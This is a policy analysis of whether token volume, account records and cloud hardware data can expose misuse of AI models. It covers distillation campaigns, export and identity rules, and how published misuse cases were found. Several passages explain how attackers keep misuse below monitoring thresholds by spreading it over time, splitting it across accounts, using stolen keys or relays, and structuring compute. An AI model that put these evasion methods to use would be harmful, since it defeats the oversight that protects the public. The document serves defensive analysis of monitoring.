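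A provider could also average its traffic over many days. If daily variations are independent, averaging over n days divides the threshold by √n. Over 30 days, Google's threshold would fall from 3.2 trillion to about 580 billion tokens a day. A campaign at that level would still use more than 17 trillion tokens over the 30 days.

This works only if the provider can predict a month's traffic very accurately. Google's total traffic grew almost sevenfold in the year to May, or about 17% a month. If the company had forecast 16%, the error would have left almost 1 trillion tokens a day unexplained, well above the new threshold. Google's own use of developer tools grew by even more between March and May, by 2.5 trillion tokens a day.

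### When misuse would change one account

The same formula works for a single account, with the account's own use as T. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day with a chatbot, at 5,000 tokens each, uses 100,000 tokens a day. People's use is irregular, so suppose s is 100%. The threshold is then 300,000 extra tokens a day. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardened test network uses 73 million tokens, more than 200 times that threshold.

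Even for this casual user, misuse spread over months can stay below the threshold. The highest estimate for advice to a team building a biological weapon was 25 million tokens. Over three months, that is about 280,000 tokens a day, just below the threshold.

A software developer's account can hide much more misuse. The average Meta employee used 24 million tokens a day. If s is 50%, the threshold is 35 million, and the run against the test network would still exceed it, but by a factor of two instead of 240. Steinberger's team used 20 billion tokens a day. On the day he posted the figures, the account had made 206,000 requests, 19% fewer than average, although that count may not cover the whole day. If s is 20%, the threshold is 12 billion tokens a day, and a campaign using 1 billion a day would not stand out.

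Attackers can also split the work across accounts. To keep 1 billion tokens a day below the thresholds, they would need about 30 accounts that looked like those of Meta's developers, or about 3,300 that looked like those of casual chatbot users.

False alarms are a greater problem when monitoring individual accounts than when monitoring total use, because there are so many accounts. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a service with a million accounts would flag about 1,350 innocent ones a day if everyone's use followed a bell curve. Real use has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, such as the day somebody first tries a coding agent, so the true number would be higher.

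A provider has to judge a new account with no history by comparing it with other accounts. Constant use by several agents is now fairly common, so it is a weaker reason for suspicion than it once was. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

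### The misuse estimates against ordinary traffic

The table below compares the highest estimate for each kind of misuse with Google's daily total. The last two columns show how long Meta's staff and Steinberger's team would take to use the same number of tokens.

| Use | Tokens | Share of one Google day | Meta's staff | Steinberger's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a biological weapon | 25 million | 0.00002% | 1 second | 2 minutes |
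| Missile guidance software | 6.3 billion | 0.006% | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| GTG-1002's espionage campaign | 2.4 billion | 0.002% | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Campaign against 30 organisations | 30 billion | 0.03% | 22 minutes | 36 hours |
| Ten agents searching for flaws for a month | 115 billion | 0.1% | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| GTG-54002's fake news, with comments | 90 million | 0.00008% | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |
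| Dating-app fraud, two weeks | 11.8 billion | 0.01% | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| A million persuasive conversations | 15 billion | 0.01% | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| One day of 100 million people's messages | 250 billion | 0.2% | 3 hours | 12 days |
| The same messages with earlier conversation | 5 trillion | 5% | 2.5 days | 8 months |

With k = 3 and s = 1%, misuse has to reach 3% of the daily total to be visible. Only the most thorough form of mass surveillance would use that much. The government responsible would probably run it on its own machines, as Mali's intelligence service does for its dossiers, so it wouldn't appear in Google's traffic.

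The table makes misuse look easier to detect than it would be, because it treats every job except surveillance as if all its tokens arrived on the same day. Spread over a month, the search for flaws would add about 4 billion tokens a day, or 0.004% of Google's daily total.

Errors in the estimates matter little at Google's scale. The 30-billion-token campaign would have to be more than 100 times larger to reach Google's threshold in one day, and the fake news more than 35,000 times larger. But the campaign would only have to double to reach a small provider's threshold of 60 billion tokens in one day, so a modest error in the estimate could affect whether it was visible.

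### Copying a model through its answers

Copying a model is more likely to be detectable by volume, because the copier needs many answers from it. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. In illicit distillation, the copier collects the answers in bulk without permission, usually through fake accounts.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, so that Alibaba could train its own models on both. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account.

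Anthropic also reports campaigns by other Chinese developers. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek, 3.4 million over 17 days to Zhipu, and 400,000 over 20 days to Xiaomi. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with all of these companies.

Anthropic gives no token counts for the campaigns, and an exchange can be almost any length. A hard question with long written-out reasoning might take 10,000 tokens. A step late in an agent's job might take 100,000, most of them from earlier text in the job. The next table shows results for both lengths. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns ran for all 92 days from May to July.

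| Campaign | Exchanges per day | Tokens per day at 10,000 each | Tokens per day at 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | 3 million | 30 billion | 300 billion |
| Alibaba, average | 1.6 million | 16 billion | 164 billion |
| DeepSeek | 860,000 | 8.6 billion | 86 billion |
| Moonshot | 250,000 | 2.5 billion | 25 billion |
| Zhipu | 200,000 | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20,000 | 0.2 billion | 2 billion |

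At the lower figure, Alibaba used as many tokens on its busiest day as the hypothetical hackers would use against all 30 organisations. At the higher figure, it used more than a model would need to read a day's messages from 100 million people, if the model read each message without the earlier conversation. Alibaba's three-month total would be 1.5 trillion tokens at the lower figure and 15 trillion at the higher. If its model had 100 billion active parameters, then by the simple rule for converting tokens to computing work, the busiest day would occupy about 350 H100 chips at the lower figure and about 3,500 at the higher.

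The requests from Steinberger's coding agents averaged 79,000 tokens. Alibaba targeted similar work, including software engineering and long agent tasks, so its true average may be closer to 100,000 tokens than to 10,000. Zhipu's may be lower, because it used many of its exchanges to have Claude tidy up reasoning it had already captured, which a model can do one passage at a time.

Alibaba's peak would be between 0.03% and 0.3% of Google's traffic, but Alibaba's requests went to Anthropic, so Anthropic's total matters more. At s = 1%, the peak would need to reach 3% of that total to be visible. It would do so if Anthropic processed less than 1 trillion tokens a day on the lower estimate of the peak, or less than 10 trillion on the higher one. If Anthropic had as much traffic as OpenAI's APIs did in March, the peak would be at most 1.4% of it, too small to be visible.

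Even if traffic were averaged over the 92 days of Alibaba's campaign, errors in forecasting growth could easily hide it. For a service with 22 trillion tokens a day, averaging would lower the threshold from 650 billion tokens a day to about 68 billion, and the higher estimate of Alibaba's average, 164 billion, would exceed that. But 164 billion is less than 1% of the service's traffic. Google's API traffic grew by about 40% in the three months to October, and a forecast of growth like that could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

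The individual accounts were not very conspicuous either. An account making 860 exchanges a day sends one request every 100 seconds around the clock. That would be strange for a person typing questions, but Steinberger's agents each made about 2,500 requests a day. Each of Alibaba's accounts would have used between 8.6 million and 86 million tokens on the peak day, or between about a third and almost four times the average Meta employee's use.

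Other companies spread their requests more thinly. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. These customers thought they were using Kimi and were making ordinary requests, so the traffic looked ordinary. Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers for training. Xiaomi's requests averaged about 13 per account per day. Zhipu's were more concentrated, with 273 accounts each sending about 280 requests a day in one ten-day run.

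The volume stands out once somebody connects the accounts. A single customer openly using 1.5 trillion tokens in three months would pass the mark that nearly 500 of Google's Cloud customers reached in a year. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This also lets it add up the accounts' use.

Future campaigns may be smaller. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A developer can also copy a model without sending it any requests. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Those users had already generated the tokens for their own purposes, so the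 purchase added nothing to Anthropic's traffic.

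## What can a cloud company see of the inference run on its machines?

A cloud company usually knows who is renting its chips and how hard the chips are working, but it normally can't tell what anybody is asking the model to do. For example, Anthropic could add up Alibaba's use of Claude because it had records for each of the 3,500 or more accounts. Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic, had less detailed records, in which Alibaba's requests were part of Anthropic's total computing use.

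### One request and five sets of records

Suppose somebody uses a coding app to ask for an exploit against a company's server. The app adds instructions and some code files, bringing the request to 20,000 tokens, and sends it to a model provider. The provider runs the model on chips it rents from a cloud company, perhaps in a building owned by a separate data centre operator.

The user's computer may keep a copy of the conversation. The app's developer knows the user's login and payment details and can store the text. But the developer may send all its users' requests through a single account with the model provider. The provider then doesn't know which user made a request, though it can read the request unless it has agreed to zero data retention.

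The cloud company has much less information. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what it can record. The customer has to state how many machines it needs, what kind, and for how long. The cloud company also measures the traffic between those machines, how much data goes in and out, and how much energy they use. Some cloud companies record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Cloud companies don't collect the customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

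The exploit request would barely show up in these records. With a 100-billion-parameter model, 20,000 tokens would keep one H100 busy for 20 seconds at a fifth of its peak speed, and use about 6 watt-hours. In practice, several chips share the work, and each handles many people's requests at once. The data centre operator may have only electricity readings for whole rooms.

A cloud company may learn little about use even from its customers' bills. A model provider that reserves 10,000 chips for a year typically pays for them whether they are busy or idle, so a rise in use would appear in the energy records but not in the spending.

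When somebody rents chips to run an open-weight model, the cloud company deals with them directly and has their name, billing address, card details and IP addresses, if these are genuine. But no model provider is there to read the prompts. The hypothetical 30-billion-token campaign against 30 organisations would need 12 H100s for about a month, costing around $17,000, and a start-up testing a chatbot could easily rent as much.

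A cloud company that serves models itself, as Google does with Gemini, has account records and content as well as hardware data, so its ability to find misuse comes mostly from its work as a model provider. Heim and colleagues exclude such ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider.

| Arrangement | Customer in the cloud company's records | Who can read the prompts, apart from the user |
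|---|---|---|
| An app uses a model provider that rents chips | The model provider | The app's developer and the model provider |
| Somebody rents chips to run an open-weight model | The renter | Normally nobody |
| An app uses a model that the cloud company serves | The app's developer | The app's developer and the cloud company |
| Somebody runs an open-weight model on their own chips | None | Nobody |

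### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help governments oversee AI by keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the rules. This depends partly on whether the companies can tell training from inference in billing and hardware data.

Network traffic is one of the clearest differences between training and inference. In a large training run, many chips process different batches of text and then combine their corrections to the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Each round of corrections is about as large as the model, or 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each.

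Inference involves no such corrections. The machines mostly receive questions and send answers, and text takes up little space. The 30 billion tokens of the hypothetical hacking campaign would come to about 120 gigabytes, less than a single round of corrections. Some internal traffic remains, because a large model may be spread over several chips that pass intermediate results to one another.

A training run also keeps its chips busy for weeks or months and should exchange almost no data with the outside world, whereas inference for the public, and the power it uses, rise and fall with demand.

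However, developers now use a lot of inference during training. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, as for the first stage of its training. During such work the chips generate text much as they would for the developer's customers, so a cloud company could correctly identify inference that none of those customers had requested.

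To estimate the amount of computing, the cloud company can multiply four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Twelve H100s running for 30 days at a fifth of their peak speed would perform about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP. To convert that to tokens, the company needs to know the model's size. The chips could have processed 31 billion tokens if the model had 100 billion active parameters, or about 440 billion if it had 7 billion. If 96% of the text came from a cache, the totals could be up to 25 times higher, ignoring the compute used for attention. Records of memory use would help the company guess the model's size, but its token estimate could still be off by a factor of ten or more.

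Seferis and Fist propose that the cloud company classify each job by comparing it with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training. One that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training", and somebody should inspect it. They suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, a hundredth of the amount at which developers had to report training under the revoked American executive order.

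They support the procedure by argument and give no accuracy figure. They mention that researchers have tried to classify jobs using published records from computing centres, but say those jobs don't represent the training of the most advanced models. They choose to accept extra false alarms because they think missing a dangerous training run would be worse than inspecting a harmless job.

The procedure has no category for inference, so it would flag misuse only by accident. Seferis and Fist count the operations the chips could theoretically perform. By that count, the 30-billion-token campaign comes to 3 × 10^22 operations, about a thirtieth of the 10^24 threshold. A system that read the messages of 100 million people on 2,900 H100s would pass the threshold in about four days. Inspectors might then discover the surveillance while looking for a training run, but they would also have to inspect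 many ordinary chatbots.

### Telling harmful use from harmless use

A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whatever the text it processes means. A request to exploit a software flaw and a request to repair it can be equally long and go to the same model, and the hardware records would then be almost identical.

Neither Heim and colleagues nor Seferis and Fist offer a way to tell harmful from harmless inference without seeing its content. Heim and colleagues list finding more measurable properties that correspond to threats as an open problem.

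The size and timing of messages carry some information about how a model is being used. Thousands of short replies throughout the day suggest conversations, while a few long jobs suggest coding agents. But a dating app with fake profiles and a shop's customer service chatbot would both produce thousands of short replies.

Network traffic might reveal more about hacking. If rented machines keep trying to connect to the networks of 30 unrelated companies, the cloud company has reason to be suspicious, whether or not the customer is using AI. But an attacker can avoid suspicion of this kind by running only the model on the rented machines and launching the attack from somewhere else.

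Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the rest of it. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary technology into chips and machines would take two to four years. A customer might then be able to prove that it was running an approved model with the safety filter still in place. This would show that the model was less likely to help with misuse, but not what people were asking it. Attackers would have no reason to volunteer this proof, so cloud companies would have to demand it from everyone who rented enough chips.

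Cloud companies already have a legal duty to detect and report child sexual abuse material, an example Heim and colleagues give. But that duty concerns what files contain, which a company can't learn from a power reading or a count of chip-hours.

### Dividing the work

Any rule that applies above a certain amount of computing gives people a reason to stay below that amount. In finance, "structuring" means splitting a large payment into small ones that a bank doesn't have to report. Seferis and Fist study the equivalent in AI, which they call compute structuring.

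A developer could split a training run into consecutive jobs, passing the partly trained model from one account or cloud company to the next. It could also run the parts at the same time, or disguise the whole run, for example by adding fake internet traffic to make it look like inference.

Seferis and Fist think that cloud companies could detect a training run even if the developer split it into consecutive jobs, split it into parts that run at the same time, or disguised it. To find consecutive jobs, the companies would link each job to a verified customer, add up the customer's jobs over time, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Parts that run at the same time have to exchange corrections, which creates a regular pattern of traffic. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold in experiments with 32 H100s, but Seferis and Fist argue that the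 remaining traffic would still be easy to detect for a very large model. A disguise can only add activity, because the developer still needs all the computing for the training.

The method fails if the parallel parts of a job hardly need to communicate. Seferis and Fist regard this as a possible future problem for training, but it is already normal for inference. An agent attacking one company needs nothing from an agent attacking another. Attackers could split the 30-target campaign across 30 accounts, each using about 280 chip-hours and paying about $550, with no traffic between them. A threshold low enough to catch each account would also catch anyone who rented one H100 for 12 days.

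Two more of Seferis and Fist's assumptions fit inference poorly. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, but many more can rent out a dozen chips. Ord similarly points out that inference doesn't need the large, centralised sites that big training runs do. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, before the model is out of date. A group searching for software flaws can use fewer chips for longer, though some attackers are also in a hurry.

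A cloud company can add up a customer's compute use across several accounts only if it knows that the accounts belong to the same customer. This is one argument for requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities.

### Checking who rents the chips

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the duty would also cover foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The proposal would also let the government restrict access for foreigners who use the services for malicious cyber activity.

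The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one of which is no longer in force.

Even if the rule took effect as proposed, the government would learn little about inference. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that cloud companies would have to report transactions they knew could result in a foreigner training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Running an existing model, even for a large hacking campaign, would not trigger that report.

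Heim and colleagues note that records from identity checks can help trace an incident to the people responsible. For example, if the police found that an attack came from a rented machine, they could ask the cloud company who had rented it.

The checks would miss many of the known cases, though. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the services covered are those that let customers run software that "is not predefined". That includes renting chips to run an open-weight model, but probably not sending prompts to Claude, as the groups in Anthropic's reports did. The duty to verify identities would also apply only to foreign customers.

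### The American rule on remote access

The newest American rule covers inference, but only in large amounts. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in another country that it would have needed a licence to import. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipments.

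The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

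Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

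BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule partly by the risk of misuse, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It refers to running models as well as training them. But by the estimates in earlier sections, most of this misuse would need far fewer chips than the threshold. With a 100-billion-parameter model, 760 H100s could process about 66 billion tokens a day, more than twice what the whole 30-target campaign would use.

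Mass surveillance could require enough chips to exceed the licence threshold. A Chinese company that rented 2,900 H100s abroad to read the messages of 100 million people would have to rent them from a data centre with a licence. The same system for 25 million people would need about 720 chips, just below the threshold. State agencies that use their own machines in their own country would not appear in the licence records.

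The government's main source of information is the licence application. Data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and exporters must report some shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Officials could learn from this which Chinese companies want large amounts of computing abroad, but not what anybody asks a model.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its visitors. To use the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer's chips are doing, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the customer.

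To keep companies from dividing the work, BIS also applies the threshold to the total for "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as one system. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at both.

The rule would not have exposed Alibaba's copying of Claude either. Alibaba sent its requests to Anthropic through fake accounts, so a cloud company that checked its customer would have found Anthropic, an American company.

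Another BIS rule, in force since 15 January 2026, gives the government more specific information about a smaller group of users. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS now considers applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

An applicant for a license to export H200 chips to China or Macau must describe how the buyer will prevent military and weapons-related users from getting remote access, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The applicant must also list the intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. The list could reveal a suspicious customer before they used any chips, but it would not help much if a customer with a harmless name misused the chips or let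 somebody else use them.

### Reporting duties elsewhere

Ansari found that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary British code has provisions on inference. Ord writes that California uses a threshold based on computing and revenue to determine which companies must meet its transparency requirements. A government would not learn from any of these rules how much inference a particular customer used.

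A bill in the US Congress would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, which would produce data on whole sites (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

At one kilowatt per H100, 50 megawatts would power 50,000 chips, enough to process more than 4 trillion tokens a day with the 100-billion-parameter model. Of the misuse estimated so far, only the most thorough form of mass surveillance, at 58,000 H100s, would fill such a site. An annual environmental report would show that the site existed and consumed resources, but it would show the same for a site that ran chatbots.

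### Privacy, cost and competition

The main objection to closer monitoring is that companies put confidential code, customer data and trade secrets on rented machines. In response, Heim and colleagues propose using only data that cloud companies largely have already. Seferis and Fist add that cloud companies could identify customers to regulators by number instead of by name. Both measures would protect customers but leave out the information that would show misuse.

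Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that it could make American cloud companies less attractive to foreign customers, particularly governments.

To limit the burden, they would apply the scheme only to customers whose jobs cost at least tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That threshold makes sense for the training runs they mainly want to oversee, but even a $10 million job costs almost 600 times as much as renting chips for the 30-target campaign.

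Extending the checks to smaller customers would involve many more cloud companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the American identity-check proposal, says most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. A small company has to spread the fixed cost of an identity-checking system over fewer customers.

Identity checks may also fail against the most capable attackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to break into American infrastructure. ITIF doubts that identity checks would have stopped the group, and worries that the checks would divert money and attention from finding actual attacks.

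Identity checks could still hinder less careful criminals, who would need a false identity or somebody else's account. But some already use other people's accounts. The extortion gang that Anthropic calls GTG-50014 ran some of its agents on AI keys stolen from its victims, so an identity check on those accounts would have identified the victims rather than the gang.

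## How has misuse been found, and what did volume contribute?

Model providers have uncovered most of the real misuse described so far, mainly through content, tips and links between accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that an unusual volume of use first alerted it to any of the operations below.

### What exposed the published cases

Anthropic's September report gives the most detail about discovery for the nine influence operations it describes. Anthropic found two of them through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, pointed Anthropic to the propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about banned users in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to the operation that ordered tweets in batches of 50.

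Anthropic says "internal detections" found two more cases, the Turkish company's fake accounts in Malaysia and four accounts that wrote for Russian state media. It says its own investigations found the other five, but not what prompted those investigations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes the discovery of one operation, "No Bell", to a lead from Meta. The operation, probably Russian, published articles about African politics under the name of a scholar who seems not to exist. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI reports that it found a network in Cambodia through a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran romance, investment and gambling frauds. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) explains how the company connected two groups of Chinese accounts, but not how it first noticed them.

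Tips help because each company sees a different part of an operation. Meta can see that people in Russia run a page that claims to be a Kenyan news outlet. OpenAI can see somebody writing the articles, but an article about African politics is not suspicious by itself.

In the clearest case of misuse discovered through content, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The application proposed that a military institute look for mutations that help the virus spread and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

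Links between accounts usually helped to extend an existing investigation. Shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts belonging to GTG-14022, the Chinese contractor that wrote briefings about dissidents. Some users also identified themselves. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs, then named their institutions in conversations with Claude. One fraudster in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

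Volume probably mattered most in the campaigns to copy Claude. Anthropic says it looks for "signals of irregular activity" in account metadata to find the networks of fake accounts behind these campaigns. These signals could include volume, but Anthropic doesn't list them. The accounts in Alibaba's first group also had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses, so volume wasn't the only possible signal.

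| What first exposed the operation | Cases |
|---|---|
| A tip from outside | Central African radio propaganda and Kenyan tweets (Anthropic); "No Bell" and the Cambodian fraud network (OpenAI) |
| A content classifier | The chikungunya grant application (Anthropic) |
| "Internal detections" of an unstated kind | Malaysian fake accounts and Russian state media (Anthropic) |
| Internal investigations, with no trigger given | Five influence operations and four weapons projects (Anthropic) |
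| Account metadata, described only in general terms | Campaigns to copy Claude (Anthropic) |
| Nothing stated | Six hacking groups and ten surveillance operations (Anthropic); two Chinese influence networks (OpenAI) |
| Unusual volume, named as the trigger | None |

The table can't show which method works best, because it leaves out everything the companies missed. A company that searches mainly by content will mostly find misuse through content. The companies also choose what to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical.

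One of OpenAI's cases suggests how much the published record may leave out. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned all this from a small amount of editing, and would have missed it if the user had edited the reports by hand.

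### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, but the study doesn't give separate counts for the two. It included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail. The researchers summarised each account and matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

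They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would have given a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim.

The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

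The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The likely reason is that a model can supply techniques its user never learned. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced and technically mature operation five years ago. A beginner can now get that range by asking a model, so counting techniques no longer separates skilled attackers from unskilled ones very well. Skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

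How people used the model was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude link many stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". This is limited evidence about compute, because the study gives no token counts, and an agent can use billions of tokens on a single technique. Every account in the study was malicious, so the results don't show whether heavy use distinguishes malicious accounts from innocent ones. The researchers also chose accounts with plenty of detail, which may have left out many that did very little.

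### Stolen keys, rotating accounts and relays

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model through the customer's account. Anthropic says a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing power that somebody else pays for, and cover, because the records point to the key's owner.

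GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between them, so its requests mixed with those of the legitimate owners. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members.

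Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens this took. If the hacktivist ran one agent day and night at 5 to 16 million tokens an hour, as in the hacking tests, it would use 120 to 384 million tokens a day. Suppose one of the keys belonged to a company that normally uses 1 billion tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 20%. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal would go off at 600 million extra tokens a day, so the whole campaign could run on that company's key without triggering it.

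The campaign would be much easier to detect in a small customer's account. If a company normally used 5 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 50%, the alarm would go off at 7.5 million tokens above normal. Even a tenth of the campaign would exceed that. The company might also notice before the provider, since it knows what its software should be doing and pays the bill.

Other attackers have used stolen keys in much the same way. The extortion gang GTG-50014 used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from an AI company, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in about four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

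Someone who rotates accounts splits their use into many small totals. To recover the combined total, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together, and a shared network is imperfect evidence of that. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so adding up the whole group's use would have counted three companies as one.

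Reseller relays have the opposite effect, because they combine many people's use under one account. The relay that carried the orthopoxvirus grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If it handled 30,000 exchanges in a few days and the grant took 60 of them, the grant made up 0.2% of the account's use. A high total might suggest that the account was a relay, but it would not identify the virologist.

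Anthropic traced the relay operator's logins to proxies (intermediary servers) that an account farm had also used before Anthropic banned it. Such evidence can expose a relay however much traffic it carries. But it doesn't identify the relay's customers, who can find another relay if the provider bans this one.

Keys, accounts and relays are also parts of the same market. GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. A relay may therefore run partly on accounts used without their owners' knowledge.

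### Finding 100 accounts among 100 million

Even without these disguises, volume would produce far too many false alarms, because malicious accounts are so rare. Suppose that a service has 100 million accounts and 100 of them are malicious. It flags the 0.1% that use the most tokens, which is 100,000 accounts, and these include half of the malicious ones:

50 malicious accounts ÷ 100,000 flagged accounts = 1 in 2,000

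A flagged account would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being malicious, compared with one in a million for an account chosen at random. But spending an hour investigating each of the 100,000 flagged accounts would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Suspending them all instead would cut off 99,950 innocent customers, including many of the company's largest.

A second signal can greatly shorten the list. Suppose a content check picks out 80% of malicious accounts and 1% of innocent ones. Of the 100,000 flagged accounts, it would keep 40 malicious ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so one in 26 would be malicious. The investigators' work would fall to about 1,040 hours. A third signal of the same quality would leave 32 malicious accounts and ten innocent ones.

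These figures assume that the signals are independent. Round-the-clock activity would be a poor second signal because many heavy users run agents overnight for ordinary reasons. If filtering for it kept 80% of the malicious accounts but also 20% of the innocent ones, only one in 500 of the remaining accounts would be malicious.

Volume does help in this example. If the service used the content check alone on all 100 million accounts, it would flag 80 malicious accounts and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flagged account in 12,500 would be malicious. Checking only heavy users avoids most of those false alarms, but it also misses the 50 malicious accounts that use few tokens. Someone who needs a few answers about a pathogen would probably be among those 50, which is a good reason to run biological classifiers on everyone's requests.

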